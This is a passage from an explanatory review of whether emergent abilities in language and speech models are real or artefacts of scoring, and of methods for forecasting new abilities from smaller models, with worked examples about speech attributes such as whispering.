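In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected many examples, from other researchers' work, of abilities that only larger models have. Typically, the score stays near random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rises well above it. In one test, models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, at 13 billion parameters, and then the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters for a similar rise.

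Even experts can misread a flat curve. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of word meanings, even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat guessing on the same test without the major design changes they had suggested.

Wei and colleagues recognised that the choice of score might partly explain the jumps. For six tasks, they also measured the loss on the correct answers, which depends on the probability a model gives them. This loss improved with size even among models that scored no better than guessing, so these models were improving in a way the score didn't measure. Wei and colleagues still counted the six abilities as emergent, because they couldn't tell from the loss at what size the score would start to rise.

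### How a steady improvement turns into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that a score can exaggerate a steady improvement if it requires many things to go right at once. Suppose a speech model reads sentences of 20 words, and a reading passes only if every word is correct. If the model gets each word right with probability p, independently of the others, a sentence of L words passes with probability

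P(all correct) = pᴸ

The table shows what happens as p rises. The last column uses a more lenient pass mark.

| Chance of getting a word right | Average number of wrong words | Sentences with no errors | Sentences with at most one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% | 7% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% | 39% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% | 74% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% | 98% |

Across the first three rows, the number of wrong words falls from 4 to 2 to 1, while the share of perfect sentences rises about thirtyfold. Someone who saw only that share might conclude that the model had suddenly learned to read.

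Schaeffer and colleagues connect p to model size through the loss. They assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, N:

loss = (N / c)^α

where c is a constant and α is negative. If the loss uses natural logarithms, p = e^(−loss), so the chance of L correct tokens is e^(−L × loss). Suppose each tenfold increase in size halves the loss. A model that starts with p = 80% then improves to 89%, 95% and 97%, and its chance of getting 20 tokens right in a row goes from 1% to 11%, 33% and 57%. The loss follows the same rule at every step, so nothing sudden happens to the model.

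Small tests make the rise look even sharper. At p = 80%, the true share of perfect sentences is 1.15%. A test with 20 sentences, the number that Amazon used for each category in BASE TTS, would find no perfect sentence 79% of the time, because 0.9885²⁰ = 0.79. The chart would then show a zero, as if the model couldn't do the task at all. With 1,000 sentences, researchers would expect 11 or 12 successes and could see that the model was weak but not incapable. (Amazon's linguist gave grades from 1 to 3 rather than a pass or fail, so this calculation doesn't apply directly to BASE TTS.)

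The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. In synthetic speech, one error often leads to more. If errors always came in groups of five within a sentence, a model with p = 80% would read 20% of sentences perfectly instead of 1%. At 90% and 95%, it would read 60% and 80% perfectly. The share of perfect sentences would then rise steadily with p, so the formula can overstate how much of a jump the scoring creates.

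### Evidence from arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When every digit had to be right, scores on four- and five-digit answers stayed low and then jumped as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same answers by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct each one, and found that the models improved steadily with size. On a larger set of problems, even the smallest model gave exactly correct answers more often than chance.

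This is good evidence that exact scoring contributed to the jump in arithmetic, but it comes from only four models. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next one down, so the results don't show what happens between those two sizes. Counting wrong digits is also an odd way to judge addition. If the right answer is 5,000, 4,999 has four wrong digits and 9,000 has only one. A model could improve on this measure by learning how long answers usually are and roughly what the first digit should be, before it learned to carry.

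Wei and colleagues had already tried scores that give partial credit, and the jumps remained on the three tasks they examined. However, two of these scores, BLEU and ROUGE, are based on matching sequences of words, and Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that both drop steeply when the error rate rises slightly. A perfect three-word answer can get a BLEU score of zero because it contains no sequence of four words. The simulations don't cover BLEURT, which Wei and colleagues also used.

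The second body of evidence comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for text models. Its developers had proposed a measure of how sudden an improvement is:

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change from one model size to the next)

The emergence score is negative if the lowest result comes from a larger model than the highest result does. Suppose five models, ordered from smallest to largest, score 0%, 15%, 30%, 45% and 60%. The range is 60 points and the typical step is 15, so the emergence score is 60 divided by 15, or 4. If the models instead score 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 60%, the range is the same but the typical step is 1, so the emergence score is 60.

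By this measure, at most 5 of the 39 scoring methods in BIG-Bench produced possible jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, and more than 92% of them appeared under two methods. These were exact match and the multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. This fits their explanation, but both methods are also natural ways to score many tasks, so the 92% would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use them.

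The researchers then deliberately created jumps in image models. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild photographs, much as a codec does with sound. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Other networks improved gradually at recognising single handwritten characters, but showed a jump when the researchers required several in a row to be correct. These experiments show that the choice of score alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced the jumps in language models.

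Some jumps may also be flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about 10 families of models. That makes about 88,000 combinations, each a chance to find an unusual curve. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number at about a million, which is too high.

Their paper concludes that some earlier claims of emergent abilities in large language models appear to be mirages, but it explicitly doesn't claim that these models can't have such abilities. Schaeffer put it more strongly in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

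### Pass marks, cut-offs and averages in audio

Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test speech or music, but audio researchers use several scores that could have the same effect. The table of 20-word sentences shows the effect of one of them, a pass mark based on word errors. A model that gets 90% of words right reads 12% of the sentences perfectly, but 39% would pass if one error were allowed. Changing the pass mark therefore changes the model size at which reading seems to begin.

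Speaker similarity is another example. Suppose researchers count a clone as successful if software rates its similarity to the original voice above 0.75. Five models of increasing size have average similarities of 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. The share of successful clones depends on how much the scores vary between clips. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the shares are as follows.

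| Average similarity | Successful clones, if scores vary little (standard deviation 0.05) | Successful clones, if scores vary a lot (standard deviation 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 0.65 | 2% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 16% | 37% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 84% | 63% |

A cut-off produces a sharp rise only if most clips cross it at about the same model size. If some voices are much easier to clone than others, clips of different voices cross it at different sizes and the success rate rises more gradually. Developers who choose the cut-off after seeing the scores can decide which model appears to make the breakthrough. With a cut-off of 0.65, the success rates in the middle column would reach 50% two models earlier.

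Averaged listener ratings can hide a jump. Suppose listeners rate 100 lines from 1 to 5, and five of the lines call for a whisper. A small model never whispers, so it gets a 4 for each ordinary line and a 1 for each of those five, for an average of 3.85. A larger model reads the ordinary lines no better but whispers whenever it should, and gets a 4 for every line, for an average of 4.00. The average differs by only 0.15, which could easily be mistaken for a slight improvement in sound quality.

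Listeners may also create jumps. If everyone hears a voice as sad once its pitch drops by two semitones, a model that lowers the pitch a little more with each increase in size will seem to gain the ability to sound sad all at once. If some listeners need a drop of one semitone and others four, the average rating will rise gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues say they know of no studies that measure whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind. A coarse scale has a similar effect. On the scale that Amazon's linguist used, every reading without audible emotion gets a 1, so the scores don't show any progress a model makes before the emotion becomes audible.

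### Abilities that start late even with continuous scores

The most direct challenge to the "mirage" explanation comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. They trained more than 30 text models on the same mixture of English and Chinese, and compared them by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the training text, instead of by size. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and the researchers tested them on 12 sets of questions after roughly every 43 billion tokens of training.

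Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the question sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were school and professional exam questions and maths word problems, each in English and Chinese. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and up to 500 billion training tokens, scored close to chance on all four.

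The formula pᴸ doesn't explain the exam results, because the model only has to choose one of four options. Each answer is still scored as either right or wrong, so Du and colleagues also recorded the probability that the model gave to the right option. This probability also rose above chance only once the loss had fallen below the threshold. The question format isn't an obvious cause either, because a reading comprehension test with a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the exam questions were harder.

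They didn't try continuous scores on the maths problems, which require several steps and an exact final answer, so the scoring could explain why those results stayed flat for so long. But it would be a coincidence if the scoring also made improvement start at about the same loss as on the exam questions.

Du and colleagues propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This can also explain a threshold in size. If the amount of training data stays fixed, the loss falls with the number of parameters according to

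loss = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants. Here α is positive. Suppose L∞ is 1.7, N₀ is 100 million and α is 0.25. To reach a loss of 2.2, the second term has to fall to 0.5, which requires N to be 16 times N₀, or 1.6 billion parameters. Smaller models would never reach the threshold with this amount of data.

The experiment shows a late start rather than a sudden jump, because the scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. Even so, someone who extended the flat part of the curve would have wrongly predicted that the models would keep scoring at chance level.

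### One curve, two interpretations

Both sides use the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities for the answer options are from the ideal ones (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). Researchers square the difference for each option and add up the squares, so a lower score is better. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers this way, the jumps disappeared.

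Du and colleagues object that the Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. Suppose a test has four options and each is right equally often. A model that always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. The lower score is much better, but neither model has learned anything that connects a question to its answer. Only a score below 0.75 shows that the model beats guessing.

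In Du and colleagues' own experiment, the Brier score improved before the loss crossed the threshold, but it only fell below 0.75 afterwards. They think the same thing happened with LaMDA. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks. Du and colleagues infer this division from how low one of the scores is, so their argument is plausible but not certain. And if only one model beat guessing, the results can't show whether the ability arrived suddenly or gradually.

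Wei and colleagues had found a similar pattern on three multiple-choice tasks. As models grew, the loss fell for both the right and wrong options, and the two losses diverged only at the model size where scores began to rise. A steadily falling loss on the right answer is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that models are getting better at choosing it.

The same problem could arise in speech. Suppose researchers make two recordings of a line that calls for a whisper, one whispered and one in an ordinary voice, and calculate how many bits each model needs to predict each recording.

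| | Whispered version | Ordinary version | Advantage of the whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 5,000 bits | 4,800 bits | −200 |
| Medium model | 4,500 bits | 4,300 bits | −200 |
| Large model | 4,000 bits | 4,050 bits | +50 |

The loss on the whispered version falls by 500 bits each time, even though the medium model is no closer than the small one to treating the whisper as the likelier reading. The medium model has only become better at predicting speech in general, so the steady fall can be mistaken for progress towards whispering. Researchers should therefore track the score in the last column, which is continuous and compares the right delivery with a wrong one.

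The threshold of 2.2 doesn't apply to audio. Du and colleagues warn that losses depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens, and audio codecs differ at least as much. An audio model's total loss may also be a poor measure of whether it has learned a particular attribute. In the earlier example with Mimi, tracking loudness saved 6.6 of up to 1,100 bits per second. If an attribute saves that much but occurs in only 1% of recordings, learning it lowers the average by 0.066 bits per second, or about 0.006% of the total. A model could therefore learn to whisper and researchers would hardly notice the change in its loss.

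### When only the whole task counts

An exact score can make a steady improvement look sudden, but it may still be the score that matters to users. A caller who asks a voice assistant for a ten-digit phone number can't use an answer with nine correct digits. If the assistant says each digit correctly 90% of the time, the whole number is right in 35% of cases. A modest improvement to 99% per digit makes the whole number right in 90% of cases, so the service usually works.

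As accuracy improves, longer tasks become feasible later than shorter ones. An hour of an audiobook contains about 9,000 words. If a model reads 99.9% of words correctly, it has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of reading the whole hour without a mistake. At 99.99%, the chance is 41%, and at 99.999% it is 91%. A publisher that requires flawless recordings would find the first model unusable and the last one good enough, although both make very few errors.

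Wei and colleagues make a similar point about text. They consider exact match the only sensible score for a task such as unscrambling the letters of a word. But for an hour-long audiobook, the word error rate describes quality better than a pass or fail, because most listeners would forgive one mispronounced word. The choice of score should depend on how much a mistake matters to the user.

This argument supports using exact scores, but it doesn't show that anything changed abruptly inside the model. Across the same series of models, usefulness can rise suddenly while the error rate falls steadily.

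### How far the evidence goes

Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that the choice of score can create a jump and that it explains much of the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic. Du and colleagues have shown that some abilities start late even with a continuous score, although they tested such scores on only two exams. These findings are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities might appear abruptly, and discuss one possible reason. If a network learns many separate skills and a task needs several of them, the task becomes possible only once the network has learned the last of those it needs. To whisper on cue, for instance, a model might have to recognise the cue, work out which words it applies to and produce a whisper.

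In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) likewise find that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. Like Krakauer and colleagues, they prefer evidence of a mechanism inside the network to a sharp curve, and they say that researchers haven't yet tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list in this way.

Some writers consider the shape of the curve almost irrelevant. In his review *Emergence* (2025, updated July 2026), McKenzie defines an emergent property as one that a system has and its individual parts lack. He says that nobody has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the debates over scores and loss thresholds miss the fundamental nature of emergence in neural networks. His example is recognising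 cats, an ability that belongs to the whole network and not to any single neuron.

By that standard, even a small speech model that can read one sentence aloud has an emergent ability. The disagreement about scores and thresholds matters much more to a developer who wants to know whether the next model will be able to whisper.

Berti and colleagues also describe jumps that a smooth average can conceal. When researchers train the same model several times from different random starting weights, the runs sometimes split into those that learn a task and those that don't. Suppose they train ten copies of a speech model at each of four sizes, and 1, 3, 6 and 9 copies learn to whisper on cue as the size increases. The average success rate would rise smoothly from 10% to 90%, even though each copy either whispers reliably or not at all. Amazon's comparison of three models and Xiaomi's single training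 run couldn't reveal such a split.

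## Whether new abilities can be forecast from smaller models

A company that has trained a few small speech models may want to know what a model ten times the size will do before paying for it. Researchers can forecast fairly well how accurately the larger model will predict recordings, which its loss measures. They can also forecast scores on some existing tests, where a test might be a set of 100 lines that call for a whisper. Foreseeing an ability that nobody is looking for, such as VibeVoice's singing, is much harder because the usual methods start from an existing test.

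### Forecasting the loss

A scaling law for loss is a formula that researchers fit to models they have already trained. The most widely used form is

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became.

Suppose E is 1.7 and both exponents are 0.3. A small model's limited size adds 0.4 to the loss and its limited data adds another 0.4, for a total of 2.5. Since 10^−0.3 is about 0.5, increasing N and D tenfold roughly halves both terms and lowers the loss to 2.1. Two more tenfold increases lower it to 1.9 and then 1.8. Training compute grows with N × D, so each step requires 100 times as much compute as the one before.

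Many researchers concluded that such laws don't hold for very small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute this apparent failure to poor tuning of the settings chosen before each run, such as the learning rate. They fitted the formula to text models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations a rough one appeared, and with 256 it was accurate.

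Small models need more tuning because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would all miss that range 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% of the time for the larger one. The same problem could exaggerate a jump in ability between small and large speech models. If a company gives its smallest model the settings that suit its largest, the small model may fail only because of those settings.

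Even a well-fitted law becomes unreliable far from the data. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the formula to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed closely near the sizes they had trained but gave very different values for E. This affected a comparison of two network designs, in which one was projected to overtake the other beyond the tested sizes if each could have its own E, but never if both had the same E.

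Forecasts from smaller models also require the training data to stay the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, and they warn that this no longer holds when the data change. A company that adds a million hours of podcasts to the training data for its next model can't assume its old forecasts still apply.

### Why a known loss doesn't give a known score

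To get from loss to a test score, researchers often fit an S-shaped curve:

score = floor + height / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

The floor is the score from guessing, L₀ is the loss at which the model is halfway to its best score, and k sets how steep the rise is. If every existing model scores near the floor, many values of L₀ fit equally well, so the curve can't show when the rise will begin.

Multiple-choice tests also make forecasting harder. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced where predictability is lost, using five families of text models and twelve sets of questions. On one set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer rose with training compute, with a correlation above 0.75, for about 90% of the questions. When they compared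 the right answer only with the other options, that share fell to about 40%. It fell further when they marked each answer as right or wrong.

The score depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. A model that gives the right answer 40% chooses correctly if each of three wrong answers gets 20%, but not if one of them gets 50%. Suppose four models of increasing size give the right answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, while the strongest wrong answer gets 5%, 25%, 25% and 45%. The probability of the right answer rises steadily, but the models' choices are right, wrong, right and wrong.

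These shifts don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability between two wrong answers matters only if one of them can become more probable than the right one. The Brier score was hardly more predictable, since it also depends on the wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer separately, but they haven't shown that this works.

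Forecasts for speech have a similar problem. In the earlier example of a line that calls for a whisper, the large model needed 4,000 bits to predict the whispered version and 4,050 to predict the ordinary one. Even a very good scaling law that forecast both numbers to within 1% could be off by 40 bits on each, which is enough to reverse their order. The company could therefore forecast almost exactly how well its next model will predict speech and still not know whether the model will be more likely to whisper the line or say it in an ordinary voice.

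### Combining many public models

A single family of models rarely includes enough sizes to fit a good curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore combined 77 public text models from 21 families. Some families learn much more than others from the same amount of compute, so the team described each model by its scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Three combined measures, S₁ to S₃, captured about 97% of the differences in these scores. The forecast for another test was

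score = 1 / (1 + e^−x), with x = b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + c

If x rises in equal steps from −4 to −2, 0 and 2, the score rises from 2% to 12%, 50% and 88%. Someone who has tested only a few models could mistake this rise for a jump.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones, using four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. The forecasts were accurate, and much better than those based on training compute. Many of the weaker models already scored almost perfectly on arithmetic, so for that task the team made the test harder by lowering the compute cutoff between weaker and stronger models to a quarter of its original value.

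They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held up, which is strong evidence because nobody could have fitted the formulas to models that had not yet come out.

However, the method needs the stronger model's scores on the standard tests, so it mainly predicts one test from others. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, a company would first have to estimate those scores from the planned compute, which adds another source of error. Some of the weaker models must also score at least slightly above chance on the new task. For speech, researchers would need dozens of public models scored on the same tests, and those tests would have to cover what each codec preserves.

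### Fine-tuning small models to see what comes next

When every existing model scores at chance, there is no rising curve to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that they could get an earlier signal by training small models directly on the task. They describe an ability by the loss T at which it starts:

score = floor + slope × max(T − L, 0)

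A model with a loss above T scores at the floor, and the score rises as the loss falls below T. Fine-tuning raises T, so weaker models begin to succeed, and more training examples raise it further. The team fitted

T = k × (log n)^α + C

where n is the number of fine-tuning examples. They then extended this curve down to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt, which gave a forecast for models without any fine-tuning.

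They fitted the formulas to saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion. For all four tests, they predicted the starting loss to within 0.1 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). They could do this using models trained with 4.3 times less compute for general knowledge, 3.9 for maths problems, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common sense.

An error of 0.1 nats can still be large in practice, as the team's forecast for Meta's LLaMA 2 models shows. The largest of these, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of a set of hard programming problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would start at a loss 0.15 nats below that model's, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). At that scale, lowering the loss by 0.1 nats requires more than doubling the model's size. They could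 not check the forecast because LLaMA 2 has no model that large.

It isn't known why fine-tuning shifts the starting point. Fine-tuning may speed up a change that would have happened later, or bring out an ability the model already has.

Researchers could try the same method on whispering by fine-tuning small speech models on 250, 1,000 and 4,000 whispered lines, finding the starting loss for each amount, and extending the curve towards zero examples. A model that whispers because the narration calls for it hasn't received any worked examples, but the formula has no value for n = 0, so the researchers would have to use n = 1. In the text experiments, the forecasts changed little when the team set n to 1 or doubled the number of examples in the prompt.

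### Measuring a success rate of 1 in 100,000

A model that scores zero on a short test may still succeed occasionally. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let a model answer the same question again and again until one or two answers passed, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The number of passes divided by the number of attempts gives the success rate. They derived a formula for how this rate P should grow with model size:

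P = e^(−c / N^α)

Suppose a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and one with a billion succeeds once in 1,000. The formula then predicts success rates of 1.6% at 10 billion parameters, 8% at 100 billion and 22% at a trillion. A test with 100 attempts would probably miss the ability in the first two models.

The team trained two series of text models, fitted the formula to those with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and used it to forecast the scores of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. They made one forecast from the average success rate on the whole test and another by fitting each question separately, also using the loss on the right answers.

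| Test | Actual score | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Questions about dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper highlights the first result, where the question-by-question forecast was off by only 0.05% of the actual score. The same method was off by 3% in the second series, 2% on dates and 19% on films. These are good forecasts, but they cover a short distance, since the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one and used about 2.6 times the training compute.

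In eight other tasks, the models had to learn deliberately strange patterns from a few examples. On five of them, the success rate rose faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded, which left too few data points to judge.

Hu, Liu and colleagues suggest that a network may contain two mechanisms for the same task, and that the one weaker in small models improves faster and takes over. A formula with two mechanisms fitted the results better, but it has more adjustable constants, and the team didn't look for the mechanisms inside the networks. They also show mathematically that a task with several steps should improve more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step increasingly limits it.

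OpenAI has claimed a much longer range for its forecasts of GPT-4. Snell and colleagues report this range as 1,000 times the compute, for abilities that smaller models already showed, while Hu, Liu and colleagues report 10,000 times. Berti and colleagues point out that OpenAI didn't disclose its method and acknowledged that it couldn't predict some abilities.

This approach would suit whispering, since researchers can generate the same line thousands of times, but they would need software to find the whispers. If a model produces a whisper in 1 of 100,000 attempts, a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 ordinary readings would flag about 100 of them along with the one real whisper. A person would then have to listen to all the flagged clips.

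### How often the fitted curves fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results from text models on 46 tests. Only 18 (39%) showed the smooth improvement that a simple formula requires. On the others, larger models got worse, improved and then declined, varied erratically, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

Small changes in the experiment could also change the trend. On one common-sense test, scores rose smoothly in one study but went up and down in another, which offered fewer answer options. A test with yes-or-no questions showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. On a third test, the text used to measure the loss determined which training dataset looked better. The 39% therefore reflects how researchers ran these experiments as well as how models learn, and Lourie, Hu and Cho accept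 that better methods might raise it.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network trained on the records of 144 past training runs. It forecasts from a text model's test scores in the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. These probabilities contain information that the average loss leaves out, because two models can have the same average loss and make very different errors.

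Across 66 tests, the network's forecasts missed the later scores by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 points for the S-shaped curves, even though the curves used the true future loss. The curves' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on new runs of familiar ones. The network's 80% intervals were also about right, containing 77.6% of the actual scores.

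Many of these scores barely change during training, so an error of 2 points is less impressive than it sounds. On the general knowledge test, always predicting the average score from the training records would have given an error of only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. On the yes-or-no questions, the figures were 7.0 and 5.3. The network also needs data from the first fifth of the run, so a company can use it to decide whether to continue training a large model but not whether to start.

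### The same model with different random starting weights

All these curves assume that models of the same size end up with similar abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text models from 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten versions of each size that differed only in their random starting weights. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of digits. All ten versions succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, but at smaller sizes some never learned the task. Those that learned it did so at very different points in training, although larger models were faster on average.

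The team also found a likely cause. Attention heads, the parts of the network that draw information from earlier tokens, suddenly began to focus on the tokens that mattered for the task. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the last saved version from before the change, that version gained most of the ability. Each of the main experiments used a single prompt, but the team reports that the findings also hold with several.

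Developers who train only one model per size can easily misjudge where an ability begins. Suppose that 20% of small models, 50% of medium ones and 90% of large ones learn to whisper on cue. With one run at each size, there is a 36% chance that only the large model learns it, a 36% chance that only the medium and large models do, and a 9% chance that the small and large models do but the medium one doesn't. Companies using identical methods could therefore report different thresholds by chance.

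A forecast for such an ability should therefore be a probability, which is hard to estimate. If 7 of 10 small models learn to whisper, the true rate could plausibly be between 35% and 93%. Training the largest model even ten times would usually be too expensive.

Even fine measurement can give little warning of a new ability. In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, the probability of the right answer stayed very small and then jumped between two saved versions of the model. Hu, Liu and colleagues found smoother growth, but they compared finished models of different sizes and averaged over many questions, which can hide sudden changes on individual questions.

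### Scaling laws for speech

All these forecasting studies used text models. The scaling laws that Cuervo and Marxer fitted suggest that speech models trained without text improve their command of grammar and meaning with compute up to a thousand times more slowly than text models do. If so, training a speech model to talk as sensibly as a good chatbot would take an extraordinary amount of compute.

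Later work improved the outlook by changing the training method. Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, trained several dozen models that started from text models and learned from sequences that switch between text and speech. These models improved more efficiently with compute. The results also suggested spending more of the compute budget on larger models and less on additional training tokens than the earlier laws implied. The earlier laws can still hold for models trained only on audio, but a scaling law applies to a particular way of training, so a forecast based on it can fail when the method changes.

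Both studies concern the content of generated speech, and vocal attributes may follow a different pattern. A speech model that starts from a text model benefits from what the text model learned about grammar and the world, but the text model had no recordings of a creaky voice to learn from. Interleaving may therefore help much less with delivery than with meaning. The small effect of transcripts in the experiment by Manakul and colleagues also suggests this.

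Łajszczak and colleagues predicted that larger versions of BASE TTS would read difficult sentences with better delivery. The prediction was too vague to be a useful forecast, because they specified no model size or score and almost any improvement would have confirmed it.

Loudness would be a good first test because software can measure it. Suppose a company trains models with 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters on audio without loudness labels, then tests how far each follows requests to speak louder. If the gains are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the trend suggests 0.4 for a model with 3 billion. The company should publish that forecast, with a range based on several runs per size, before it trains the larger model. It should also compare the forecast with the simplest alternative, that the larger model will do no better than the best existing one. A result of 0.39 would support the trend,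 whereas the simpler forecast would be closer if the result were 0.31.

If small models don't respond to such requests at all, the company could look for an easier task that models learn earlier. For whispering, this might be speaking in a breathy voice. Berti and colleagues describe research that used simple tests of this kind to predict later abilities in text models. Emergent abilities were harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable. Someone would still have to show that audio models which learn breathiness early also learn to whisper early.

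### Abilities for which no test exists

Each of these methods requires someone to name the ability first. Ruan's curves need scores on the task, Snell's method needs examples for fine-tuning, and repeated sampling needs a way to recognise a success. A company could forecast its next model's loss almost perfectly and still not know that the model would be able to sing. Theory offers little help so far. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines emergence through the behaviour of an infinitely large model, which doesn't give the size at which a particular ability will appear.

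The training audio offers some clues about what a model might learn. Researchers could sort a large sample of recordings by sound, listen to each group and list what they find, such as yodelling, stage whispers or people imitating a trumpet. They could then write tests for these abilities before the model has any of them.

A list of the sounds in the training data can't predict when a model will learn to produce each one. Yodelling might appear in the next model or only in one a hundred times larger, depending on how common it is in the data and how much learning it improves the model's predictions. The list would also miss new combinations, such as a yodelled whisper, and faults like GPT-4o's imitation of its users. A list for GPT-4o might well have included "two people taking turns", but few people would have predicted from that entry that the assistant would answer in the user's own voice.
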